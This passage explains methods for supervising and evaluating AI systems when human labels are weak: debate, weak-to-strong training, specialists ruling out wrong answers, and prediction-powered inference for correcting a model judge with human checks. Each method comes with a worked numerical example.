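Another way to keep judges from deferring to the system is to hide its answer. In a debate, the judge need not know which side the system would have chosen. But a debate works only if true arguments are more persuasive than false ones, and Jones and colleagues found limited evidence of this. Their assistants were more persuasive when arguing for the truth only if the participant was already very confident in an answer.

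Recchia and colleagues point out that they tested simple methods on people without expertise, and that their results provide little evidence about stronger methods such as longer debates. Experts, or people with an easier way to verify claims, might resist the bias better.

### Training on a weaker labeller's answers

Critiques and debates are meant to improve the labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) asked how much a capable model can learn if the labels stay poor. They trained strong models on labels from weaker models, which stood in for human raters, and trained others on correct labels to see how well strong models could do. The models trained on weak labels usually did better than the weak labeller but not as well as those trained on correct labels.

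The researchers measured success as the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (strong model trained on weak labels − weak labeller) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak labeller)

Suppose a weak labeller is right 70% of the time, and a strong model reaches 82% accuracy when trained on the weak labeller's labels and 90% when trained on correct labels. The gap recovered is (82 − 70) / (90 − 70), or 60%.

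A strong model can outperform its labeller because it has already learned a lot from earlier training, so the weak labels mainly have to show it which task to do. Like the speech recognisers trained on human transcripts, it can average out random mistakes but not systematic ones. If half of the labeller's 30 points of error are systematic and the model copies all of them, it can score at most 85% and recover at most 75% of the gap. A more capable model may copy systematic mistakes more exactly.

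Calculating the gap recovered requires correct labels, both to score the models and to train a comparison model. A developer whose raters can't judge the outputs lacks those labels, and would have to assume that results from easier tasks carry over.

### Specialists who rule out answers

Another proposal is to collect partial judgments from specialists in different fields and use them to score or train a system, even if nobody could answer the whole question. For example, a heart specialist may not know which of four diagnoses is right, but she can often say that the one heart condition on the list is wrong.

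For each of 1,000 questions with four options, suppose a specialist rules out one wrong option, selected at random from the three. A system gives the ruled-out answer to 60 of the questions. Any wrong answer has a one-in-three chance of being the one that the specialist ruled out, so the system probably got about 180 questions wrong. Its estimated accuracy is 82%:

accuracy = 1 − 3 × (60 / 1,000) = 0.82

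The estimate has a margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points. It would be 2.4 points if the researchers knew the right answer to every question. They would need more than three times as many questions to get that precision from ruled-out answers.

The calculation also assumes that specialists are as likely to rule out a tempting wrong option as an absurd one. If they mostly rule out options that are easy to dismiss, the system will rarely have chosen them, and its accuracy will look too high. The method also needs a short list of possible answers. A specialist can reject a claim in a long report, but many other possibilities remain.

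### Correcting a machine judge with human checks

Many developers use a language model to score the outputs of other models, because it can read far more than people can. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) lists known biases in these scoring models, including a preference for longer answers and for their own outputs. Researchers therefore have to compare the model's scores with human ones, which can be expensive, since an expert cancer doctor may charge up to $500 an hour.

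A method called prediction-powered inference needs only a sample of human verdicts. Count a pass as 1 and a fail as 0. For every output, the human verdict equals the machine's verdict plus the difference between them, so the same is true of the averages. The machine's average is available for all the outputs, and people can estimate the average difference by checking a random sample:

corrected pass rate = machine's pass rate on all outputs + average (human verdict − machine verdict) on the sample

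Suppose a machine passes 92% of 100,000 outputs. People check 400 of them at random and find that the machine wrongly passed 25 and wrongly failed 5. Each wrong pass counts as −1 and each wrong fail as +1, so the average difference is (5 − 25) / 400, or −5 percentage points. The corrected estimate of the pass rate is 92% minus 5 percentage points, or 87%.

The margin of error depends on how much the differences vary. Thirty of the 400 differences are −1 or +1 and the rest are zero, so their variance is 30/400 − 0.05² = 0.0725. The usual 95% margin is 1.96 × √(0.0725 / 400), or about 2.6 points. If the researchers ignored the machine and used only the 400 human verdicts, the variance would be 0.87 × 0.13 = 0.113 and the margin about 3.3 points. They would need roughly 620 human checks to reach the 2.6-point margin that way, so using the machine saves about 220 checks.

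A less accurate machine saves less and can make the estimate worse. If it disagreed with people on more than about 46 of the 400 outputs, with the same average difference, the researchers would get a smaller margin of error from the human verdicts alone. They also have to choose the sample at random. If they checked only suspicious-looking outputs, the average difference would not apply to the rest.

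When people can check only a few dozen outputs, even an unbiased estimate can be too noisy to use. Unell and colleagues studied this problem in a related task, estimating how closely a machine judge's scores track human ones. Their method draws 20 random samples and keeps the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them across all the outputs. People then score only that sample. This reduced the average error by 18.7% compared with an ordinary random sample. The method depends on the other models being a good enough guide to which samples are also typical of human scores.

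Prediction-powered inference uses human verdicts to correct the machine's, so it fails if the human verdicts are wrong. Suppose the raters in the example overlook half of the faulty outputs and never reject a good one. If they find 13% of the outputs faulty, the true figure is 26%, and the real pass rate is 74% instead of 87%. Checking 4,000 outputs instead of 400 would shrink the margin of error to about 0.8 points, but the estimate would still be 13 points too high.
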